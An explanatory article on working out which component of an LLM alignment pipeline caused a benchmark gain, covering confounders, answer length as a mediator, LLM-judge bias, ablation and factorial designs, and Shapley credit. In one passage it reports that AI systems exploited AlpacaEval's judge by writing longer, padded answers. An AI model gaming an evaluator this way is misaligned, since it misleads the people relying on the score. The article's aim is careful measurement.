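# How to tell which part of an alignment pipeline caused an improvement

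## The parts of an alignment pipeline and the ways a gain can mislead

An alignment pipeline is the sequence of training stages that turns a base model, which can only continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people prefer. Each stage has replaceable components, such as a dataset, a reward model or a loss function. Researchers who propose a new component usually train one model with it and one without it, test both, and credit the component with the difference in score. But the component may have caused only part of that difference, or none of it. The two models may differ in several other ways, and on open-ended questions the score usually comes from another language model, which makes errors.

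### From base model to trained policy

Most pipelines begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes the usual sequence for reasoning models as SFT, an optional stage of direct preference optimization (DPO), and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, records gains at all three stages. Some pipelines are longer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages that a team at Amazon ran on a public base model with 106 billion parameters: SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, on code and on instruction following, then three stages of tool use, and finally reinforcement learning against a learned reward model.

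Researchers call the model in training the policy. Given a prompt *x*, it assigns a probability to every possible answer *y*. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write that probability as a product over the answer's tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

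Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. SFT adjusts $\theta$ to make the example answers more probable. Those examples often come from a stronger model, called the teacher. Chang and colleagues took all 9.01 million of their SFT samples from 17 public datasets, but DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and several Qwen models had written many of the answers. The results of the SFT stage therefore depend partly on models outside the pipeline.

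Preference data come next. Each record holds a prompt and two answers, and notes which answer a person or a model preferred. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other. To turn such records into a numerical reward, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use in this form:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w) + \exp r(x,y_l)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

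The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for the quality of an answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, and raw reward scores can therefore mislead. The reward model in the Rufus-Air pipeline gave the preferred answers an average of −4.23 in one dataset, HH-RLHF, and 9.60 in another, HelpSteer3, and Chang and colleagues warn readers not to rank the datasets by such figures.

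A reward model $r_\phi$ is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training picks its parameters $\phi$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, taken here over the preference dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$. The loss falls as the model gives the preferred answers higher scores than their rivals. Policy training then looks for the policy that solves

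$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Without that price the policy can drift towards answers unlike any that the reward model learned from, where its scores mean little, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. (Papers call $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. The reference model of a benchmark, described below, is something else.)

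DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution, in which the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only policies. Write $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the reward that the current policy implies. The reward-model loss then becomes a loss on the policy itself:

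$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both implied rewards are zero and the implied chance of the recorded preference is 50%. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the other by 5, the margin in the bracket becomes 1 and the implied chance rises to 73%.

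Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the policy during training, scores them with the reward model, and reinforces those that score higher than a separate network, the value function, predicted. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which saves memory by dropping the value function. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is often used with far more samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with a program that checks the answer, for instance by running software tests, and can be used with different algorithms, including PPO and GRPO.

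Changing one of these choices often changes others. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides preference training into preference data, learning algorithm, reward model and the prompts for policy training. DPO trains directly on the preference data and needs no reward model or policy-training prompts. Switching from DPO to PPO therefore adds both, along with freshly sampled answers, even if the preference data stay the same.

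The order of the stages also makes a gain hard to attribute, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that a single sequence cannot separate the effect of the current stage from effects inherited from earlier ones. Its experiments therefore follow five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Chang and colleagues followed one path, measuring every stage after SFT against the model it started from, and SFT itself against the finished model that the base model's developer had released. Their coding-agent stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 65.6 to 67.8. After two more stages, the finished model scored 65.6 again, and the team could not tell which stage had undone the gain because nobody had tested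 the model between them.

### How a judge's verdicts become a win rate

Programs can check proofs and patches. For answers they cannot check, such as advice or short stories, researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Comparing every model with every other soon takes a very large number of judgments. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) needed 173,250 comparisons per judge for 22 models and 750 prompts. The common benchmarks therefore compare every model with one fixed reference model. Their papers often call this model "the baseline", but that word is better kept for the pipeline without the new component.

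AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe it, the judge sees the tested model's answer $z_m$ and the reference model's answer $z_b$ and returns the probability $f(z_m, z_b, x)$ that the tested model's answer is the better one. The win rate is the average over prompts, as a percentage:

$$\text{win rate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805} f\big(z_m^{(i)}, z_b^{(i)}, x_i\big)$$

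A model compared with itself has a win rate of 50%, and a win rate of 30% becomes 70% when the two models are swapped. According to its documentation, *AlpacaEval* shuffles the order of the answers because a judge may favour one position, and it counts identical answers as half a win for each model.

Arena-Hard also reports a win rate against a reference model, but calculates it in more steps. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. The judge writes its own solution, then rates its preference between two answers on a five-point scale. It judges each prompt twice, with the answers' positions swapped, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. Li and colleagues then fit a Bradley-Terry model, which here estimates the strength of whole models rather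 than single answers, and convert those strengths into win rates. They resample the judgments repeatedly to get a confidence interval. Version 2.0 of the benchmark has 500 technical and reasoning prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts.

A model's win rate depends on the reference model it is compared with, sometimes heavily. Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model, won 26.5% of comparisons when AlpacaEval used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as its reference model, and 2.6% after the benchmark moved to GPT-4 Turbo and a newer judge. The reference model also affects rankings. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 reference models on Arena-Hard v2.0 and compared the resulting rankings with human votes using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely. With one judge, tau ranged from 0.58 with Qwen3 32B as the reference model to 0.32 with o3. Because o3 beat every rival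 on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, those prompts could not help rank the other models. The choice of reference model mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

When researchers test a component by scoring the old and new pipelines against a reference model, the judge never compares the two pipelines directly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using a reference model when only two or three models are being compared or when there is a natural opponent. The old pipeline is a natural opponent for the new one, yet published gains still tend to be differences between two indirect scores.

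### A 12-point gain and three threats to it

This example and its numbers are invented. A lab has a pipeline of SFT followed by DPO on an older preference dataset. It replaces that dataset with a new one, D, and the DPO loss with a new loss, L. The win rate against the same reference model on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts rises from 30% to 42%, or about 97 more wins. The average answer grows from 1,500 to 2,100 characters. In its draft paper, the lab credits the 12-point gain to D and L.

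Suppose the lab also rebuilt its SFT data with a stronger teacher while it was preparing D. The teacher is then a confounder, meaning something that differed along with the component and could itself explain the gain. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2019) defines a confounder as a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. In a lab, the common cause is often when the model was trained, since a team training in autumn has both the new dataset and better teacher models than it had in spring. Such confounding is easy to find in real comparisons. The SFT model of Chang and colleagues scored 90.8 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, against 84.2 for the developer's own finished model on the same base, but the two models differ in their data, their teachers and every stage of training after the base model.

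Whether the teacher counts as a confounder depends on what the lab claims. When the stronger teacher wrote the answers inside D, it is part of what D contributes if the lab claims that D as released is a better dataset, but it is another possible explanation for the gain if the lab claims that its method of choosing preference pairs is better. Two readers can therefore accept the same numbers and disagree about the gain if they have different claims in mind.

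If D and L caused the extra 600 characters, length is a mediator, meaning that the components change it and it in turn affects the score. Preference data can make answers longer without anyone intending it. Chang and colleagues measured three public preference datasets after filtering and found that the preferred answers in Arena Human Preference averaged 1,055 tokens, against 624 for the rejected ones. In HH-RLHF the averages were 79 and 73. A lab that switches from HH-RLHF to Arena Human Preference therefore trains its policy on data that favors long answers much more strongly. Dubois and colleagues call length a confounder in one passage and a mediator in another. "Mediator" is the right word when comparing pipelines, because the answers are written after training and their length cannot have affected it.

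Measurement bias comes from the judge, which gives some feature of an answer more credit than it deserves. Dubois and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers. Without any further training, it won 22.9% of the comparisons when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. Some of the difference may be deserved, because a fuller answer can be better. Human annotators also tended to prefer length. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, they chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths clearly differed, compared with 68% for the benchmark's GPT-4 judge.

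The size of a judge's bias among ordinary answers is a poor guide to its size after training has pushed answers towards what the judge prefers. A gap of four percentage points looks small, and AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because people showed a similar preference. Dubois and colleagues report that once the benchmark became a leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the preference in ways that human readers would probably not have rewarded.

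### Total effect and direct effect

Causal inference has precise terms for the question that length raises. Let $A$ record which pipeline answers a prompt, with 1 for the new one and 0 for the old. Let $Y(a)$ be the judge's verdict when pipeline $a$ answers, and $M(a)$ the length of its answer. The total effect is the average verdict on the new pipeline minus the average verdict on the old:

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$$

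The 12 points estimate the total effect of D and L only if the pipelines match in everything except D, L and their consequences. Longer answers are one of those consequences, so the total effect includes any points they added.

The direct effect is the part that remains when the mediator is held fixed. Write $Y(a,m)$ for the verdict on pipeline $a$ when its answer has length $m$. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes two versions:

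$$\text{CDE}(m) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1,m)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0,m)]$$

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1,M(0))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0,M(0))]$$

The controlled direct effect (CDE) compares the two pipelines with all responses set to one chosen length, say 1,500 characters. The natural direct effect (NDE) compares them with each response set to the length the old pipeline produced for that prompt. Pearl calls the natural version "attributional", which suits the question of which part of a pipeline caused a gain.

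Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the natural version with an imaginary pupil, Bo, and a college-preparation course that also raises self-awareness. Bo's readiness for college is 4 out of 10 without the course and 9 with it. If Bo took the course but self-awareness stayed where it would have been without it, readiness would be 7. The total effect is 5 points, of which 3 are direct and 2 come through self-awareness. In the lab's case, answer length takes the place of self-awareness, and the old pipeline's answers score 4 and the new pipeline's 9. The 7 is hard to measure because it is the score the new pipeline's answers would get at the old length, and the new pipeline doesn't write at that length. Dubois and colleagues' length-controlled win rate estimates a related quantity by statistical adjustment.

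Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not, in general, give the share due to length. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) cautions that this framework defines no indirect effect. If better content raises the win rate more in long answers than in short ones, the remainder depends on which length the researcher chose. The direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves carry a risk of thrombosis. Similarly, a new loss could make the content of answers slightly worse but still raise the win rate by making them longer.

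Longer answers can raise a pipeline's score because they add useful content or because the judge rewards padding. Suppose the old pipeline answered a question about a tax form in three sentences and left out a deadline. The new pipeline adds the deadline, which makes the answer longer, and a careful reader would prefer it. On another prompt, the new pipeline restates the question, gives the same three sentences as the old one and closes with a summary, and the judge wrongly prefers that answer too. Holding length fixed tends to remove both gains, so the direct effect that remains can be near zero even when the new pipeline is better, while a large total effect may come from padding.

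Asking people which answer they prefer helps, but less than one might hope. In the AlpacaEval data, a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of annotators 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human annotator. According to the benchmark's documentation, this suggests that the annotators may themselves be biased towards length. Crowd workers who skim will also reward the padded tax answer, so the people doing the check need to know about the deadline.

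### What else may have changed

A draft paper that mentions only D and L leaves many other possible differences between the runs at 30% and 42%:

| Possible difference | How it could raise the win rate | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher behind the SFT answers | The policy is better before D and L enter | Confounder |
| Number of preference pairs or training steps | More training of any kind might have helped | Confounder |
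| Tuning of the learning rate and $\beta$ | The lab tried ten settings for L and kept the old defaults for DPO | Confounder |
| Instructions or sampling settings at test time | The new model answers under better conditions | Confounder |
| Length and formatting of answers | D and L change them, and the judge responds | Mediator |
| Version of the judge | The same answers now get higher marks | Measurement bias |
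| Source of the labels in D | The judge, or a related model, chose the preferred answers | Measurement bias |
| Overlap between D and the 805 prompts | The policy has practised on the test | Measurement bias |
| Seed, or choice of the best of several checkpoints | A lucky run gets reported | Chance |

Preference data may overlap with the test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues list the test portion of HH-RLHF among the sources of AlpacaEval's prompts, and labs commonly train on other portions of it. Even if those portions share no prompts with AlpacaEval, they may resemble it more than the lab's older data did. *Olmo 3* reports removing overlaps between the data for its reinforcement-learning experiments and the earlier training data, so that leakage would not be mistaken for an effect of RLVR.

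Even if the lab ruled out every row of the table, it could not tell from its two runs how much of the 12-point gain came from D and how much from L, because it changed both together. If L works well only on data like D, the gain may not be a simple sum of their separate effects.

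## Choosing ablations that show which component did the work

An ablation is a run in which researchers remove or replace one component to see how the score changes. The lab in the running example has scores for the old pipeline (30%) and the new one (42%). To separate the effects of the dataset D and the loss L, it needs two more runs, one that trains a policy on D with the old DPO loss and one that trains a policy on the old dataset with L. All four runs start from the same SFT model, so the teacher used for the SFT data cannot explain any difference among them.

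| | Old loss (DPO) | New loss L |
|---|---|---|
| **Old dataset** | 30% | 31% |
| **New dataset D** | 36% | 42% |

L adds 1 point on the old dataset and 6 points on D. D adds 6 points with the old loss and 11 with L. The discrepancy of 5 points is the interaction, the amount by which one component's effect depends on another being present. It comes out the same whichever component one starts from:

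$$(42-31)-(36-30) \;=\; (42-36)-(31-30) \;=\; 5$$

A positive interaction means that each component makes the other more effective, and a negative one means that their effects partly overlap. The separate effects add up to the whole gain only when the interaction is zero. Here they add up to 7 of the 12 points, so L's contribution depends on which dataset it was used with.

### Removing, adding and substituting

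A lab can test every combination of two components in only four runs. With more components, it has to choose which combinations to train, and that choice determines what the lab can learn. In the table, *k* is the number of components.

| Design | Runs | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time from the full pipeline | *k* + 1 | Each component's value beside all the others | Components that can stand in for each other |
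| Add one at a time to the baseline | *k* + 1 | Each component's value alone | Components that work only together |
| Add all in sequence | *k* + 1 | Each component's value after the earlier ones | What another order would show |
| Swap each for a simple substitute | *k* + 1 | Whether this version beats a cheap one | Whether the pipeline needs either |
| Run a chosen fraction | 2^(*k*−*p*) | Average effects | Some interactions, which mix with other effects |
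| Run every combination | 2^*k* | All effects and interactions | Nothing among the listed components, but the cost soon becomes prohibitive |

Removing one component at a time suits a lab that wants to know which components it could drop. In the example, removing D loses 11 points and removing L loses 6, which together exceed the total gain. If another lab has a pipeline similar to the old one and is considering adopting only L, it should look at the result of adding L alone to the old pipeline and expect a gain of 1 point.

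When components can stand in for each other, removing one at a time greatly understates how much each can contribute. *Beyond Static Pipelines* (2026) trained a model called SquRL to assemble workflows that turn questions into database queries. Its accuracy was 83.27% with both SFT and reinforcement learning, 78.94% without SFT and 77.37% without reinforcement learning, so each stage appears to add only about 5 points. But with neither stage, accuracy was 18.47%. Either one alone recovers most of the gain, apparently because either can teach the model to write a valid workflow. Format errors fell from 77% of outputs to below 4% in both cases. The two stages are close substitutes, although the paper calls this synergy. Their interaction is about −55 points, meaning that their combined gain is that much smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

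A component can make a large difference when added to a baseline but little when removed from the finished recipe. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tested components both ways while developing ScaleRL, a recipe for training models on mathematics. One component is a numerical fix that calculates the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them otherwise assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Adding the fix to a simpler baseline raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond the 0.02 error margin estimated from three identical runs. Removing it from the finished recipe changed little. That recipe used a different loss from the baseline, and the fix helps most with losses like GRPO's. The team kept the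 fix, and removing it did hurt performance on a larger model.

When a lab adds components one at a time, their gains sum to the total, but the credit each component gets depends on the order. If the lab adds D first, each component gets 6 points. If it adds L first, L gets 1 and D gets 11. *OpenGame* (2026) trains a model to program games, adding continued pretraining, then SFT, then reinforcement learning. It credits SFT with the largest improvement in how well the games match the request (1.9 points, from 50.6 to 52.5). That is SFT's effect after continued pretraining and before reinforcement learning, and the table has no run that measures its effect under other conditions.

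In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) added two techniques, one after the other, to a deliberately plain reinforcement learning recipe. A penalty on overlong answers lowered accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 55% to 50%, and then adding a more lenient answer checker lowered it to 45%. The checker might be harmless alone, since they never tried it without the penalty. They argue for starting from a plain recipe because a technique that improves an already complicated pipeline may only be repairing damage done by an earlier technique.

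Some components can only be replaced. A policy cannot train without a loss, so "removing" L means going back to DPO. The choice of substitute determines what the ablation measures. If the lab's claim is about how it picked the preference pairs in D, the right substitute is the same number of pairs drawn at random from the same pool. If those scored 35%, the picking would account for 1 of the 6 points that D adds with the old loss. The source of the labels can be replaced too. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) replaced human annotators with an artificial judge whose preferences were known exactly, then varied the objective, the number of responses and the quality of the reward model. A judge's unknown biases could not distort those ablations, though real annotators may be harder to satisfy.

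### Every combination, or a fraction of them

Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours for each removal run. ScaleRL has eight main components, so one full run and eight removals at that size take 144,000 GPU-hours. Testing all 256 combinations would take about 4.1 million, ten times what the team used for the entire study. Adding each component alone to the baseline and removing each one from the full pipeline needs far fewer runs: 2*k* + 2, or 18 for eight components. If a component's effect when added differs from its effect when removed by more than noise, it interacts with at least one other component, although these runs will not show which.

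With three or four components, it may be practical to test every combination. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Two of the features, labelled CC and ToC, seemed to overlap, since CC raised the quality score by 0.51 without ToC but by only 0.27 with it. The paper reports this interaction as −0.12, half the difference of −0.24, because the standard formula divides by two. Four features have eleven possible interactions (six between pairs, four among triples and one among all four). If none were real and the estimates were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance threshold. Only the CC–ToC interaction passed, and it shrank to −0.07 with two other LLM judges, so the paper treats it as suggestive.

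Fractional designs are the compromise. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) describes the construction: write out every combination of the first few components, coding presence as +1 and absence as −1, then set each remaining component by multiplying some of those columns together. Suppose the lab wants to test its stronger SFT teacher, T, along with D and L, but can afford four runs instead of eight. It sets T = D × L. Suppose also that the teacher in truth makes no difference, so the win rates are those already given:

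| D | L | T = D × L | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 30% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 36% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 31% |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 42% |

The runs with the new teacher average 36% and the others 33.5%, so the lab would credit the teacher with 2.5 points. Those points come entirely from the interaction between D and L. Statisticians call the teacher effect and this interaction aliased, meaning that the lab cannot separate them using these four runs, even with more test prompts.

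A design's resolution, written as a Roman numeral, describes which effects can be mixed up in this way. The four runs above have resolution III, where a single component's average effect can be aliased with the interaction of a pair. At resolution IV, average effects are not aliased with pair interactions, but pair interactions can be aliased with each other. At resolution V, pair interactions are not aliased with each other either, as *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains.

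Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, tested four additions to a coding agent with a resolution IV design, running eight combinations instead of 16. They chose this design because changing one addition at a time would miss two that help only in combination. On the validation tasks, searching the documentation lowered the score by 0.037 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other three additions changed it by about 0.01 or less. The combination they expected to be best was not among the eight, so they ran it separately. It scored 0.911, against 0.910 for the agent with no additions. Running a fraction of the combinations is a good way to find components worth a closer look, but a lab should still train the exact pipeline it means to recommend.

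### Dividing the credit with Shapley shares

People often want one number per component even when there is an interaction. The Shapley value, from the economics of sharing a joint profit, supplies one by averaging a component's contribution over every order in which the components could arrive. For D and L there are two orders:

| Order | Credit to D | Credit to L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, then L | 36 − 30 = 6 | 42 − 36 = 6 | 12 |
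| L, then D | 42 − 31 = 11 | 31 − 30 = 1 | 12 |
| Average | 8.5 | 3.5 | 12 |

The shares always sum to the gain because every order does. Each starts at 30% and ends at 42%, the steps in between cancel, and averaging rows that each total 12 gives a row that totals 12. With two components the calculation also amounts to splitting the interaction equally: D gets its solo 6 points plus 2.5, and L gets its solo 1 plus 2.5. For *k* components the share of component *i* is

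$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where *N* is the set of all components, *S* runs over every subset without *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score of the pipeline that contains just the components in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. Computing it exactly takes all 2^*k* scores. *HyperSHAP* (2025) applies the same idea to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), comparing every subset of the tuned values with the defaults.

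*Concorde* (2025) uses Shapley values to explain why one processor design is slower than another. It notes that they are the only way of dividing up the difference that has certain desirable properties, including that the shares add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, and a component that never changes the score gets nothing. But these are requirements for a fair division, and someone has to decide that fairness is the goal. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) appeals to intuition to justify splitting credit equally between two features that achieve nothing separately but a lot together.

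These shares don't predict how much the score will drop when someone removes a component. Removing D from the new pipeline lowers the score by 11 points, and removing L lowers it by 6. The difference between a component's share and the effect of removing it can be much larger. In SquRL, the shares are 31.6 points for SFT and 33.2 for reinforcement learning, yet dropping either stage lowers the score by less than 6. A lab that needs to save money should look at the removal runs. The shares also depend on which baseline the lab starts from and how it divides the pipeline into components. Some pipelines have no complete set of scores to average, because a combination such as PPO without any reward can't be run.

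### What made PPO better than TRPO

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that researchers too often proposed many changes at once without proper ablations. Sometimes a single change had produced the whole improvement, but readers believed that all the changes were necessary. As an example, they cited Melis and colleagues, who found that gains credited to new language-model architectures had come from better hyperparameter tuning. They also cautioned that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method, and recommended also checking robustness and reading errors closely.

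Two years later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, did the ablation for PPO, years after its release. Researchers generally believed that PPO outperformed its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), because of clipping, a rule that removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one update. But the standard PPO code also contained nine extras that the original paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The team trained simulated robots with all 16 combinations of four of these extras, choosing the best learning rate separately for each combination. They then crossed the update rule with the whole bundle of extras:

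| Version | Update rule | Extras | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO-M | PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

PPO's average reward beat TRPO's by 501 on Walker2d, and the Shapley calculation attributes 408 of that to the extras and 93 to the update rule. On Hopper, it attributes 397 to the extras and 73 to the rule. On Humanoid, PPO's gain was 220, with 288 attributed to the extras and −68 to the rule, because PPO's rule did worse than TRPO's when the extras were in place. The interaction between the rule and the extras was +298 on Walker2d, −52 on Hopper and −312 on Humanoid, so how they combine depends on the task.

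Engstrom and colleagues took PPO's extras from the standard code, but for TRPO+ they searched for the best set and included one additional extra, which may bias the comparison in TRPO+'s favor. Later summaries also tend to overstate the result. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that PPO without clipping performed indistinguishably from the full algorithm. This is true on Humanoid, but on Walker2d it scored 2,867 against 3,292, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The main finding still holds, because the extras account for most of PPO's lead on every task. The survey also describes two follow-ups. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained 250,000 agents, and Huang and colleagues listed 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games.

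Something similar has since happened in reinforcement learning for language models. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) list papers that recommend opposite techniques for the same problem, such as scaling rewards within the answers to one prompt or across the whole batch. They reran the techniques one at a time in one codebase and found that the effects of most depend heavily on the setup. For example, averaging the loss over tokens instead of whole answers helped base models but did little for already aligned models. Two papers with different setups can therefore disagree even when both report their ablations correctly.

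### Ablations that compare unlike runs

A lab can choose the right combinations and still compare them unfairly, most commonly by tuning the hyperparameters for the full pipeline and keeping them after removing a component. In the running example, the run with D and the old DPO loss scored 36%. If it used a learning rate chosen for L, and a better rate would bring it to 39%, then L adds 3 points on D instead of 6. Retuning every run takes several times as much compute, so a lab may have to settle for a small search over the one or two settings that matter most. A component can also be useful because it needs less tuning. Khatri and colleagues chose one loss over an older one partly because it was much less sensitive to its clipping setting, though they found that both reached about the same performance ceiling.

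Changing an early stage also changes the answers that later reinforcement learning trains on. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trains agents to choose settings for language-model experiments and measures regret, the shortfall from the best available choice. Regret was 0.247 for the base model, 0.190 after reinforcement learning alone, 0.144 after imitation of a teacher alone and 0.035 after both. Reinforcement learning cut regret by 0.057 on the base model and by 0.109 after imitation. According to the paper, without imitation the agent loses track during long reasoning, so reinforcement learning has worse attempts to learn from.

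Suppose the answers in a stored preference dataset D came from the lab's SFT model, and the lab wants to ablate part of the SFT data. It has to decide whether to regenerate D. If it retrains the SFT model and generates D again, it measures the total effect of the SFT change, including whatever reaches the policy through D. If it reuses the old D, it holds the preference data fixed and measures something closer to a controlled direct effect. Either choice can be right, but papers need to report which one they used.

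Unequal compute is a problem whenever the new component is an extra stage. *RLP* (2025), which brings reinforcement learning into pretraining, uses two baselines to deal with this. One continues ordinary pretraining on the same 170 million input tokens. The other gets as many tokens as it takes to match RLP's total number of arithmetic operations, which is larger because RLP also generates text while it trains. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) turns the comparison into a ratio. Its team fits a curve to the baseline's loss *L* at several amounts of compute *C*, then works out how much compute the baseline would have needed to match the new recipe:

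$$L_{\text{base}}(C) = aC^{b}+c, \qquad \text{compute efficiency} = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

On the right, *L* and *C* are the new recipe's loss and compute, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. A value of 1.25 means the baseline would have needed 25% more compute to do as well.

Equal compute at one budget may still pick the wrong winner. Khatri and colleagues model the pass rate *R* as

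$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

where *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* the ceiling, *C*mid the compute at which half the possible gain has arrived, and *B* the steepness. Take two invented recipes that both start at 0.2 with *B* = 1. One has a ceiling of 0.5 and reaches halfway at 1,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 0.6 and reaches halfway at 4,000. After 1,000 hours the faster recipe leads by 0.35 to 0.28, but after 16,000 hours it trails by 0.48 to 0.52. Khatri and colleagues saw such crossings in practice: larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress and raised the final level.

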